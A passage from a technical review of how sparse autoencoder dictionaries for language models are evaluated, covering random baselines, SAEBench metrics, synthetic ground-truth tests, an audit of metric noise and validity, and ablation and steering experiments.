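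- The frozen encoder keeps the random directions it uses to read activations, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.
- The soft-frozen decoder starts with random directions and can adjust them, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

These baselines and the ordinary dictionaries were trained on the same 500 million tokens. The main experiments used dictionaries with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

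The paper's main result is that the baselines match trained dictionaries on explanation (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). The explanation score comes from a balanced detection test with 100 texts per latent. Probing measures how accurately a classifier detects a concept from the single most useful latent.

The editing test measures whether an edit can change one fact about an entity without changing others. For example, it inserts latent values from "Tokyo" into the model's representation of "Paris". If the edit succeeds, the model's answer for the country Paris is in changes to Japan, but its answer for the language spoken there remains French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

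No single baseline produced all the headline figures. The table shows the results for BatchTopK dictionaries with an L0 of 160.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

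The 0.69 for probing comes from the frozen decoder, which scored only 0.55 on editing. The 0.73 for editing comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which scored only 0.66 on probing. Every baseline trailed the trained dictionary by more with five latents than with one. For the version of the frozen decoder in the table, Korznikov and colleagues drew the directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so the directions contained some information about the data. With directions drawn uniformly, the frozen decoder scored 0.67 on probing.

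### How much the soft-frozen decoder can learn

The soft-frozen decoder is the strongest baseline overall but also the least random. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. In 2,304 dimensions, almost every feature is nearly at right angles to a random starting direction, so a latent can move until it has a similarity of about 0.6 with nearly any feature. The closest of 73,728 untouched random directions has a similarity of about 0.10.

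Korznikov and colleagues emphasize that the limit prevents close matches. They calculate that the chance of any starting direction having a similarity of at least 0.8 to a given feature is less than 1 in 10³¹⁵, so the latents can almost never point exactly at the features. They are right, but a latent with a similarity of 0.6 has still learned a good deal about a feature.

Tighter limits are a better test because at a limit of 0.95, for example, a latent can reach a similarity of only about 0.31 with a feature at right angles to its starting point. At that limit, explained variance fell from 0.79 to 0.69, but probing fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and editing from 0.73 to 0.68. A decoder can therefore score nearly as well on probing and editing without pointing closely at the true features, which supports the paper's main argument even though the baseline isn't fully random.

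An ordinary dictionary may also stay close to its random start for some time. After a tenth of training, one JumpReLU dictionary had reached an explained variance of 0.82, against a final value of 0.86, while most of its directions still had a similarity of around 0.8 or more with their starting points. The soft-frozen baseline may therefore be more like a dictionary early in training than one that has learned nothing.

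Explanation and probing scores depend on when latents fire, which the encoder can still learn in both baselines that restrict the decoder. The frozen encoder is therefore the more relevant test for these scores. Only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on explanation, whereas the soft-frozen dictionary averaged 0.88. On probing, the frozen encoder scored 0.64, compared with 0.72 for the trained dictionary and 0.5 for guessing. It kept a little over 60% of the trained dictionary's advantage over guessing, which is a lot for latents that read random directions.

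### Close scores and small samples

Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with the baselines across two models, three layers and two designs. They made 30 comparisons on each measure, using three training runs of each dictionary and baseline. The trained dictionaries were significantly better in all 30 comparisons on reconstruction, 21 on probing and 20 on editing. In the other comparisons, three runs may have been too few to detect a difference.

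The gap on probing varied widely. For JumpReLU dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, the best baseline was 0.002 behind at layer 12 but 0.077 behind at layer 19. The headline gap of 0.03 could be noise in a comparison of single runs, since Chanin estimates that this test can't reliably detect differences below about 0.035.

Editing scores need a different baseline. An edit that changes nothing never alters the intended fact but leaves all the others alone, so it should score about 0.5. One failed dictionary in the study confirms this. It explained none of the variance and scored exactly 0.5 on probing, the same as guessing, but scored 0.485 on editing.

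At layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and in Llama 3 8B, fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53 on editing, and the baselines scored between about 0.48 and 0.52. Neither did much better than changing nothing, so these scores are little evidence of whether the baselines match trained dictionaries. The comparison is more informative at layer 12 of Gemma, where the trained dictionary scored about 0.23 above the failed dictionary and the frozen decoder scored only about 0.07 above it.

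### The model's own units

Each feed-forward layer in a transformer computes thousands of numbers from its input, and each number determines how much of a fixed direction the layer adds to its output. Like a latent, each feed-forward unit therefore has a rule for when it activates and a direction it contributes. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) scored these units with SAEBench.

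They compared the units with public dictionaries and, in some cases, with transcoders, which are sparse networks that imitate a feed-forward layer instead of reconstructing an activation. They also tested a version that kept only the ten most active units on each token, and units from a model with random weights. The table shows results for middle layers of two models. Lower scores are better for absorption.

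| | Probing | Explanation | Absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemma 2 2B** | | | |
| Dictionary | 0.846 | 0.782 | 0.087 |
| Feed-forward units | 0.827 | 0.710 | 0.000 |
| Ten most active units | 0.768 | 0.772 | 0.000 |
| Random-weight model | 0.798 | 0.679 | 0.007 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | | | |
| Dictionary | 0.879 | 0.817 | 0.097 |
| Feed-forward units | 0.876 | 0.751 | 0.000 |
| Ten most active units | 0.832 | 0.807 | 0.000 |
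| Random-weight model | 0.837 | 0.656 | 0.002 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that dictionaries offer only a limited advantage over the model's own units. The dictionaries scored slightly better on explanation, while the units scored about as well on probing and better on absorption. Most of these differences are small compared with the reported uncertainty.

The random-weight model makes these results harder to interpret. Its units did better on probing than the ten most active units of the trained model. They also had almost no absorption, even though a model with random weights has presumably learned nothing about spelling. So an absorption score near zero is weak evidence that feed-forward units are better than latents, as with dictionaries that have no latent for a letter.

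Subtracting the random model's explanation score widens the relative gap between the dictionary and the feed-forward units. In Gemma, the dictionary scores 0.10 above the random model and the units score 0.03 above it, though without the subtraction the two seem nearly equally interpretable. The ten most active units score 0.09 above the random model, but a fair baseline for them would also keep only the random model's ten most active units.

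Feed-forward units reconstruct the layer's output perfectly because they are part of the layer, but they don't give a sparse code. When Ye and colleagues kept only the ten most active units, explained variance fell to 0.16 in Gemma, compared with 0.70 for the dictionary. In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use a baseline that treats each principal component of the activations as a latent. It also reconstructs perfectly, but its L0 is about equal to the number of dimensions in the model. A dictionary's main advantage over both is that it combines sparsity with fairly accurate reconstruction.

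One author also judged 50 units of each type without knowing where they came from, and found a pattern in 14 feed-forward units, 18 units from the ten-most-active version, 15 dictionary latents and 27 transcoder latents. Of these, 8, 9, 9 and 11 respectively had patterns that went beyond particular words or punctuation.

This seems to contradict Bricken and colleagues' blind evaluation, in which latents scored much higher than neurons. But Ye and colleagues showed the annotator only the ten texts that activated each unit most strongly, while Bricken and colleagues sampled the whole range of activation. This difference could explain part of the disagreement. The studies also used different models, and each used a single annotator.

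The methods scored similarly but often found different features. Only 527 of Gemma's 9,216 feed-forward units had a direction with a cosine similarity above 0.9 to one of the transcoder's, and 41% had no match above 0.3. Ye and colleagues could not tell whether the transcoder had separated properties that the original units mix together or had introduced features that the layer doesn't use.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) built an untrained dictionary from the matrix that Gemma 3 4B uses to turn its final activations into scores for possible next tokens. At layer 19, the most useful unit in this dictionary scored 0.795 on probing, compared with 0.797 for a trained dictionary. With 50 units, it matched trained dictionaries at three of the four places tested. The matrix isn't random, because the model learned it. The result therefore shows that probing scores this high don't require a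 separately trained dictionary, though they may still require a trained model.

### Weak metrics or easy data

High baseline scores have two possible explanations. The metrics may give high scores to latents that aren't interpretable, or ordinary text may be so easy to describe that even random latents often respond to something a person would recognize.

Heap and colleagues' results suggest that random models get high explanation scores because the data is easy. If a latent in a random model fires on a particular word, a description that names the word is accurate and the judge is right to reward it, but the score doesn't show that the model learned the concept. Probing results also support this explanation, because probes are tested on new examples and the random latents must therefore carry real information. Shi and colleagues note that a linear probe can already read many properties of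 the input from networks with random weights.

Weak metrics better explain the editing and absorption results. The text does little to explain why changing nothing gives an editing score of about 0.5, or why a model with no unit for the concept gets a near-perfect absorption score.

If easy data are the main problem, the gap between trained and random should widen on concepts the model has to compute from context. This happened in chess, where the gap was wide for "the player to move is in check" but almost absent for "the player to move has a queen". Heap and colleagues caution that chess differs from language, where many meaningful concepts are rare and closely tied to particular words. But Shi and colleagues report that frozen dictionaries also do worse than trained ones on a language task that requires controlling the model's behavior by changing a few latents. Explanation and probing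 tests would therefore probably benefit more from harder concepts than from new formulas. Editing tests need a score that gives no credit for leaving the model unchanged.

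## Do the metrics agree with one another, and with the truth where it is known?

Comparing a dictionary with a random baseline shows whether its score is meaningful. But researchers mostly use scores to decide which of several trained dictionaries is best, or which design to use next, so the metrics should rank dictionaries roughly by their true quality. The metrics agree moderately well when the dictionaries are very different, but hardly at all when they are similar. Tests on artificial data with known features support one of the common metrics and count against two others.

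### The eight evaluations in SAEBench

SAEBench was an attempt to stop researchers from relying on a single number. It contains eight evaluations, several of which have already come up.

| Evaluation | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the real activation |
| Explanation | How well a language model can predict when a latent fires from a description of it |
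| Sparse probing | How accurately a classifier detects a concept from the one, two or five most useful latents |
| Absorption | How much of a first-letter concept comes from latents other than the main ones |
| Editing (RAVEL) | Whether an edit to the latents changes one fact about an entity and leaves others alone |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing some latents removes dangerous biological knowledge but not knowledge of other subjects |
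| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether removing a few latents stops a classifier from relying on an irrelevant property |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether removing a concept's latents harms the detection of that concept only |

Loss recovered is the usual measure of reconstruction. Let $H_{\text{orig}}$ be the model's normal prediction loss, $H^*$ its loss with the reconstruction in place, and $H_0$ its loss when the activation is set to zero. The score is

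$$\frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

If the three losses are 2.5, 2.6 and 8.0, the dictionary recovers 5.4/5.5 of the loss, or 98%.

Karvonen and colleagues ran the suite on more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They trained the dictionaries on middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order, so that differences in score would come from the design, width or sparsity.

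### Matryoshka leads, except on reconstruction

At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK dictionaries had the best reconstruction for their sparsity, and Matryoshka dictionaries came fifth of the seven designs. But at the L0 values researchers normally use, Matryoshka dictionaries did best on five of the eight evaluations: absorption, editing, sparse probing, SCR and TPP. They led by 30% to 40% on absorption and SCR, though Karvonen and colleagues elsewhere describe the probing result as only "near best". Someone who compared the designs only by reconstruction and sparsity, as most earlier papers did, would have passed over Matryoshka.

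The lead often disappeared at an L0 above 200, and the advantage on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M. ReLU dictionaries, the oldest design, had the worst reconstruction and did poorly on most other evaluations, but the widest ones had the highest probing scores of all when their L0 was above 200.

The best width and sparsity also depend on the evaluation. Wider dictionaries had better explanation scores and reconstruction, but most designs scored worse on absorption and SCR as width increased. TPP and editing scores were highest at an L0 above 400, probing and SCR often peaked at moderate values, and a low L0 tended to help people interpret the latents. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise. They decline to combine the scores into one because any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide these trade-offs.

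One of Karvonen and colleagues' findings reversed between versions. In December 2024, ReLU dictionaries seemed to have little absorption, but after the team improved the training method, they had the most of any design. The team thinks the earlier result was due to a high share of dead latents, since a latent that never fires can't absorb anything. If so, a training failure made the absorption score look better, and nobody could have seen this from the score alone.

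### Artificial data with an answer key

To tell which metric is right when two disagree, researchers need data whose true features they know. *SynthSAEBench* provides artificial activations with 16,384 known features, about 34 of which are present on an average input. To imitate how concepts nest in language, it arranges 10,880 of the features in 128 trees. A child feature can be present only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog", and two children of the same parent never appear together. Some features are present on a large share of inputs and others on about one in 2,000.

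The paper recommends testing dictionaries with only 4,096 latents, since dictionaries for real models presumably have fewer latents than those models have features. It scores them by MCC against the true directions and by each latent's F1 score on its best-matching feature.

Matryoshka dictionaries scored best on both despite poor reconstruction, the same pattern as in SAEBench. This is good evidence that their lead on real models isn't just an artifact of the metrics. But Matryoshka training was designed for tree structures like those in the data, and nobody knows how much of a real model's activity has that structure.

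Matching Pursuit, a design that picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before picking the next, had the best reconstruction but poor F1 and MCC. When the researchers represented the features in fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, its reconstruction improved further while F1 and MCC fell. They conclude that it was exploiting accidental overlaps between features instead of finding the features.

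The best Matryoshka dictionaries reached an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained on labels for the 4,096 most common features averaged 0.974. The activations in this test are sums of fixed directions, exactly as the theory behind sparse autoencoders assumes, so the dictionaries' lower score can't be explained by a model storing its concepts in some other form.

The scores of 0.88 and 0.974 aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers tuned a threshold for each probe to maximize its F1 but counted a latent as firing at any activation above zero. Tuning thresholds for the latents too might close some of the gap. On the other hand, the dictionary's average covers whichever features its latents match best, so a feature that no latent matches doesn't directly lower it.

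### Why F1 and MCC favor different sparsity levels

F1 and MCC both compare a dictionary with the known truth here, but they still disagree. As L0 rises, latents fire on more inputs, both correctly and incorrectly, so recall rises and precision falls. To illustrate the effect on F1, suppose a feature is present on 10,000 of a million inputs, and two dictionaries have latents with the same direction, but one dictionary has a higher L0.

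| | Correct firings | False firings | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower L0 | 8,500 | 500 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Higher L0 | 9,800 | 6,000 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 0.76 |

The F1 falls by 0.13, but the latent's contribution to MCC stays the same because MCC does not depend on firing. If the extra training signal at the higher L0 also moved the direction slightly closer to the true one, MCC would rise. Chanin's tests at different L0 values, described earlier, showed roughly this pattern.

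The two scores also moved in opposite directions when the researchers made each feature's strength vary more from one input to the next. MCC went up and F1 went down for every design. They suggest that very strong appearances make a feature's direction easier to learn, while very faint ones are hard to tell from noise.

Which score matters more depends on how the latent will be used. To add or subtract a feature, a researcher needs the latent's direction to be right and may not care if it fires faintly when the feature is absent. If the latent is meant to detect the feature, it needs to fire at the right times.

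MCC also doesn't measure when latents fire. If a perfect dictionary's decoder were shuffled so that each latent fired for one feature but added the direction of another, the set of directions would be unchanged. The best pairing would therefore still be perfect, and MCC would still be 1. The F1 in *SynthSAEBench* would fall sharply, because it matches latents to features by direction and then checks whether they fire at the right times.

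### Scoring the same dictionary five times

Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench and *SynthSAEBench*, audited six of the evaluations in May 2026: explanation, editing, SCR, TPP and two versions of sparse probing. The original version of sparse probing uses five datasets, while the newer one, sae-probes, uses 113 and chooses the classifier's settings more carefully.

Chanin began the audit by scoring one Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 latents five times, changing only the evaluation's random seed. The seed can affect, for example, which latents the test samples and how it trains its classifiers. Since the dictionary never changed, any variation in the scores was noise in the test.

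If the scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of √2 *s*. Five runs give only a rough estimate of *s*, so Chanin multiplies by 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 to get a 95% threshold. If two dictionaries are each scored once, their scores therefore have to differ by about 3.93 *s* to pass that threshold.

| Evaluation | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
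|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Explanation | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| Probing, five datasets, one latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.025 | 0.039 |
| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 10 latents removed, the smallest reliable difference is larger than the score. Averaging several runs lowers the threshold for a reliable difference, but slowly. By Chanin's formula, three runs of each dictionary lower it from 3.9 to about 2.3 standard deviations.

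The editing score varies much less across runs than the two parts it averages, one for the intended fact and one for the other facts. The parts had standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018, while the score's was 0.001. If the parts varied independently, the score's standard deviation would be about 0.013. They must therefore move in almost exactly opposite directions, so runs that change the intended fact more often also disturb the other facts more often. A paper that reported only one part would be reporting mostly noise.

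Some disagreements remain after the noise is averaged out. Chanin also did five scoring runs on a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents. On the original one-latent probing test, it averaged 0.756, clearly above the wider dictionary's 0.722. On the 113-dataset version, both dictionaries averaged 0.763. More runs wouldn't resolve this disagreement, because the two versions of the test use different data and train their classifiers differently.

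New designs can have the same problem. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces one that beat all the available baselines on SAEBench's original probing test, at both layers and both sparsity levels tested, but improved on them only marginally on the 113 datasets.

### Scores that fall during training

Chanin next trained four dictionaries on Gemma 2 2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, for 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. A dictionary ought to improve as it trains, and most scores did rise, but SCR and TPP often fell.

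TPP fell in all four dictionaries with 50 or more latents removed, but mostly rose with 20 or fewer removed. SCR fell in both BatchTopK dictionaries even with 10 latents removed, the setting Chanin treats as standard. In one of them, it fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, so the drop over the whole run was well above the noise in a single score.

Chanin calls this a clear warning sign, since by these scores an untrained dictionary is better than a trained one. But training might really make one property worse while improving others. For example, if a dictionary gradually splits a concept among more latents, removing a fixed number of them would remove less of the concept, and a falling score would be correct. The training results alone can't rule this out, so the comparison with known features matters.

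A score can also rise early and then stop being informative. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) trained dictionaries on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million activations. On many SAEBench evaluations, the dictionaries trained on less data scored nearly as well as the 500-million one, or better. But in one-to-one matching against the 500-million dictionary, only 2% of a BatchTopK dictionary's latents passed a strict test at 5 million activations, compared with 29% at 50 million. Even two full training runs often share fewer than half of their latents, so 29% is closer to the practical maximum than it sounds. The rise from 2% is still large, and probing results alone would not have shown it.

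The choice of metric can also decide which training data look best. Ghosh and colleagues compared random samples of activations with samples chosen to be as different from each other as possible. The varied samples gave higher explanation scores in 79% of comparisons, but the random samples gave better reconstruction and generally did better on editing, SCR and TPP.

### The two tests Chanin rejects

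SCR starts with a classifier that has learned the wrong lesson. In one version, the training texts are biographies of male professors and female nurses, so the classifier can succeed by using either profession or gender. The test finds the latents most strongly associated with gender, removes them, and checks how well the classifier now identifies professions on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

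$$\frac{a_{\text{after}} - a_{\text{before}}}{a_{\text{direct}} - a_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $a_{\text{before}}$ and $a_{\text{after}}$ are the biased classifier's accuracy before and after the removal, and $a_{\text{direct}}$ is the accuracy of a classifier trained on profession directly. If these are 0.60, 0.81 and 0.95, removing the latents closes 60% of the gap.

TPP uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as professions, and doesn't need a misleading training set. The test removes the latents most important for one class and measures how much more accuracy that class's classifier loses than the others do on average. If the attorney classifier loses 0.20 and the others lose an average of 0.03, the score is 0.17.

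Both tests seem like sensible ways to find out whether a dictionary keeps concepts separate. To check them against the truth, Chanin built versions of both tests and of sparse probing for the artificial data, then applied them to 35 dictionaries, covering five designs at seven levels of L0. The table gives each test's rank correlation with MCC, where 1 means the test ranks the dictionaries in the same order as MCC and 0 means no relationship.

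| Test | Few latents | More latents | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features (1, 4, 16) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for combinations of features (1, 4, 16) | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP (10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| SCR (10, 100, 500) | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

With 10 latents removed, TPP was unrelated to MCC and correlated at −0.69 with F1, so the dictionaries whose latents fired most accurately tended to get the lowest TPP scores. Chanin also ran TPP on rare features that a dictionary of this width shouldn't be able to represent separately. Scores on these features should be unrelated to the dictionary's quality, but they correlated at 0.42 with MCC. TPP therefore seems to pick up some kind of mixing between features, at least on these data.

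SCR did well with 10 latents removed, about as well as probing with a single latent. Chanin also included a perfect dictionary, whose latents had the true directions and fired at exactly the right strength, but SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained dictionaries.

The number of latents removed may explain this. In a perfect dictionary, one latent carries the unwanted feature, so removing 10 also removes nine others, some of which may help the classifier with the property it is supposed to use. In a worse dictionary, the unwanted feature is spread over more latents, so removing 10 takes out fewer unrelated ones. The effect would grow with the number removed, which fits the correlation's fall from 0.65 to −0.64.

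SCR also gave inconsistent results when Chanin changed the artificial data. Its correlation with MCC was 0.90 when feature strength varied more and −0.10 when features appeared more often. Each figure comes from only five trained dictionaries, so neither is precise, but a dependable test's correlation with MCC shouldn't vary that much.

SCR's worst correlations come from settings that Karvonen and colleagues didn't recommend. They based their main results on removing 20 latents and warned that 500 was too many for a person to analyze. Chanin still advises against using either test, and there is good reason to agree, because a test that ranks the perfect dictionary below ordinary ones can't be trusted to identify small improvements.

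Without SCR and TPP, Matryoshka leads on three evaluations instead of five: absorption, editing and, less clearly, probing. Saying that it leads on five of eight therefore overstates the case for the design, though that case is still reasonable because Matryoshka also had the best F1 and MCC on artificial data.

Researchers still use the two tests. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which appeared six months after the audit, uses both, removing 2 to 100 latents.

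### What probing does and does not detect

Sparse probing did best in the audit. It had a clear positive correlation with MCC at every setting in the table and was mostly unrelated to MCC on rare features that the dictionaries didn't track. But the second result depended on how rare the features were. In two variants of the data, the correlation on untracked features rose to about 0.7, probably because other latents tended to fire with those features.

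Probing results followed MCC more closely than they did F1, which is surprising because a probe uses only when and how strongly latents fire, not their directions. Chanin attributes this to the classifier learning its own threshold for each latent, so the faint false firings that lower F1 need not affect its predictions.

Probing is less useful for comparing good dictionaries. With 16 latents, accuracy on single features was above 0.99 for almost every trained dictionary, even though their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

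It also can't detect a broken decoder. Chanin took a Gemma Scope dictionary with about 16,000 latents and shuffled its decoder, so that each latent fired as before but added another latent's direction. A second control used random weights, with thresholds set to give the same L0.

| | Original | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
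| Explanation | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| Editing | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

The shuffled dictionary is useless for reconstructing or editing activations, but its probing and explanation scores are unchanged because those two tests check only when a latent fires, not its decoder. SCR and TPP do detect the shuffling, though they fail other checks. A researcher who drops SCR and TPP, as Chanin advises, would need the editing test or a similar one to evaluate the decoder.

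### When the winner depends on the seed

Most papers on new designs compare dictionaries that differ in one or two details. To imitate this, Chanin trained four versions of the Matryoshka design that differed only in how many nested sizes they used at each training step. Chanin trained each version three times from different random seeds and scored every run at several checkpoints.

This made it possible to split the variation in each score into differences between versions, between seeds for the same version, and between checkpoints in the same run.

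| Evaluation | Version | Seed | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Probing, 113 datasets, one latent | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Editing | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Explanation | 16% | 11% | 72% |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| Probing, five datasets, one latent | 5% | 71% | 24% |

If the version made no difference, chance would still produce a share above 5% about one time in five, but a share above 20% less than once in a thousand. Only seven of the 34 scores that Chanin examined passed 20%. Four were basic measures of the reconstruction or of how many latents were in use, two came from the 113-dataset probing test, and one was the editing score.

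On the original probing test with one latent, the seed accounted for 14 times as much of the variation as the version did. Suppose a typical paper compares four equally good designs, and the seed shifts each dictionary's score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the researchers train each design once, the highest score will exceed the lowest by about 0.02 on average and the second highest by about 0.007. If they repeat the experiment with new seeds, a different design will usually score highest.

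Rescoring the same four dictionaries won't reveal the problem, because the winning dictionary is better on that test and will keep winning. The researchers can't conclude that its design is better without new training runs.

In Chanin's experiment, a different version came first for each of the three seeds on nine of the 34 scores. Random choice among the four versions would produce this result on about 13 scores, so Chanin treats the nine as an illustration, not as separate evidence.

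Scores can vary much more across training seeds than across rescorings of the same dictionary. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports averages over five training seeds, for dictionaries trained on the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. In one case, the editing score had a standard deviation of 0.009, several times what Chanin found by rescoring either Gemma Scope dictionary (0.001 and 0.003). For probing on the 113 datasets, the standard deviation was 0.004 across seeds, compared with 0.001 from rescoring. The thresholds in Chanin's table are therefore too low for comparing designs instead of individual dictionaries. Averaging over five seeds takes five times as much training, which is probably why it is uncommon.

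### How far the rankings agree

Chanin also measured how similarly the evaluations rank the same dictionaries, after leaving out evaluations with more noise than signal. The average rank correlation between two evaluations was 0.44 among the four very different dictionaries and 0.08 among the four similar ones.

Changing the number of latents in the original probing test also changed how it ranked the similar dictionaries. The rankings with one latent and with 10 latents had a rank correlation of −0.4, the same as if four dictionaries were ranked A, B, C, D with one latent and D, A, C, B with 10.

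With only four dictionaries, a single correlation of −0.4 could easily be due to chance. The averages are more informative because they cover many pairs of scores, but they aren't very precise, since every pair uses the same four dictionaries. Many of the scores are also versions of one test at different settings, which probably makes the 0.44 higher than it would be for eight separate evaluations.

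Low agreement can have two causes that call for different responses, and one is noise. Even if two tests both measure quality, their rankings will be almost unrelated when their errors are larger than the differences between dictionaries. Noise seems to be the main reason agreement is only 0.08, and more seeds and datasets would help.

The tests also disagree because they measure different things. Widening a dictionary tends to raise its explanation score and worsen its absorption score. Averaging over more runs would only make that conflict clearer, so researchers have to decide which property they need.

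A score can also be consistent across seeds and still be a poor guide to whether the features are correct. Explained variance and similar reconstruction measures were the only group of scores that ranked the four Matryoshka versions the same way with every seed. But Matching Pursuit had the best reconstruction on artificial data without having the best features, and three of the four designs that Korznikov and colleagues tested reconstructed activations fairly well while recovering almost none of the known features. Gerasimov and colleagues found that allowing more active latents in TopK dictionaries improved reconstruction but reduced the share of latents that reappeared across seeds.

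A reconstruction score sometimes hardly measures the content of the text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines models in which a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance in the activations. The paper calls the variance outside that direction the content variance. Dictionaries for one such model, Qwen 2.5 7B, explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the content variance. These figures imply that the content variance is at most about 0.12% of the total, so a dictionary that captured none of it could still explain more than 99.8% of the total.

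### The tests nobody has checked against the truth

Chanin could not compare explanation scores with known features, because the artificial features have no meaning that a language model could describe. The editing test has a similar problem, because it needs a real model that answers questions about cities and people. The evidence for both metrics is therefore indirect. Both have low noise and rise during training, but so could a score that measures the wrong thing.

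The controls also give some reason to doubt explanation scores. The dictionary with random weights scored 0.694 and the original scored 0.790, while always answering "no" would score about 0.71 on SAEBench's standard test. Most of both dictionaries' scores may come from the many texts on which a latent does not activate.

The audit left out unlearning because that test requires models trained to follow instructions. It also left out absorption, which Chanin regards as a diagnostic for one fault, not a measure of overall quality. The distinction is fair, but Karvonen and colleagues count absorption among the results that favor Matryoshka, and many papers on new designs report it as a measure of progress.

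Absorption may be the easiest of these to check. The trees in *SynthSAEBench* contain thousands of cases in which one feature implies another, and every feature's true direction is known. Researchers could calculate how much of a general feature's direction comes from substitute latents, as SAEBench does, and compare the result with the cases in which the general latent fails to activate. The original measure of absorption would be harder to check this way, because it depends on how removing a latent changes a model's answer, and no model produced the artificial data.

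## Does a well-matched latent affect what the model does?

A latent can fire on every mention of a concept even if the model doesn't use it. Probing and explanation scores don't measure whether the model uses a latent because they depend only on when the latent fires. To test this, researchers change the latent and see whether the model's output changes. The results often don't match the scores. A latent that fails such a test can still be a good detector.

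### Removing a latent or amplifying it

The two basic tests are ablation, which removes a latent, and steering, which amplifies it. If latent *j* has activation $h_j$ and direction $d_j$, ablation subtracts its contribution from the model's activation *x*:

$$x' = x - h_j d_j$$

Steering adds more of the latent's direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_j d_j$$

Here $m_j$ is the scale, often the latent's highest activation, and α is the strength. The rest of the model then runs as usual on $x'$. Klotz and colleagues instead used edited photographs to change the input and then checked the latent.

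Ablating a latent has no effect on inputs where it is inactive, but steering with it can still change the model's output on those inputs. The two tests can therefore give opposite results for the same latent.

Researchers usually choose latents for these tests by how closely their activations follow a concept or behavior. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such evidence doesn't generally determine what an intervention will do. Suppose the activations for all the observed prompts lie in a plane. Two models could give the same output at every point in the plane but respond differently when steering moves the activations off it. Any statistic computed from the prompts would be the same for both models.

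In their tests, steering changes lay almost entirely outside the space spanned by the observed activations. But each group had at most 11 prompts, which can span only ten of the model's thousands of dimensions, so with more prompts, less of each change would fall outside that space. Researchers with access to the model can also compute its gradient, which shows how the output responds to a small change in any direction.

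Across four pairs of models and dictionaries, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a latent would raise or lower the probability of the answer in 91% to 97% of cases. A regression of the output on the latent's activation was right in only 17% to 35% of cases, probably in part because it used only the last token and so predicted no change for a latent that fires only on earlier ones.

In one example, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the latent that an activation-based method ranked first barely changed the probability, while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their overall results, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

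### Detectors and levers

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, score a latent's input and output roles separately. They apply the model's output matrix directly to the latent's direction and list the 20 tokens that the direction most promotes. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplify the latent on a neutral prompt and measure how much more likely the listed tokens become.

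One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is almost zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

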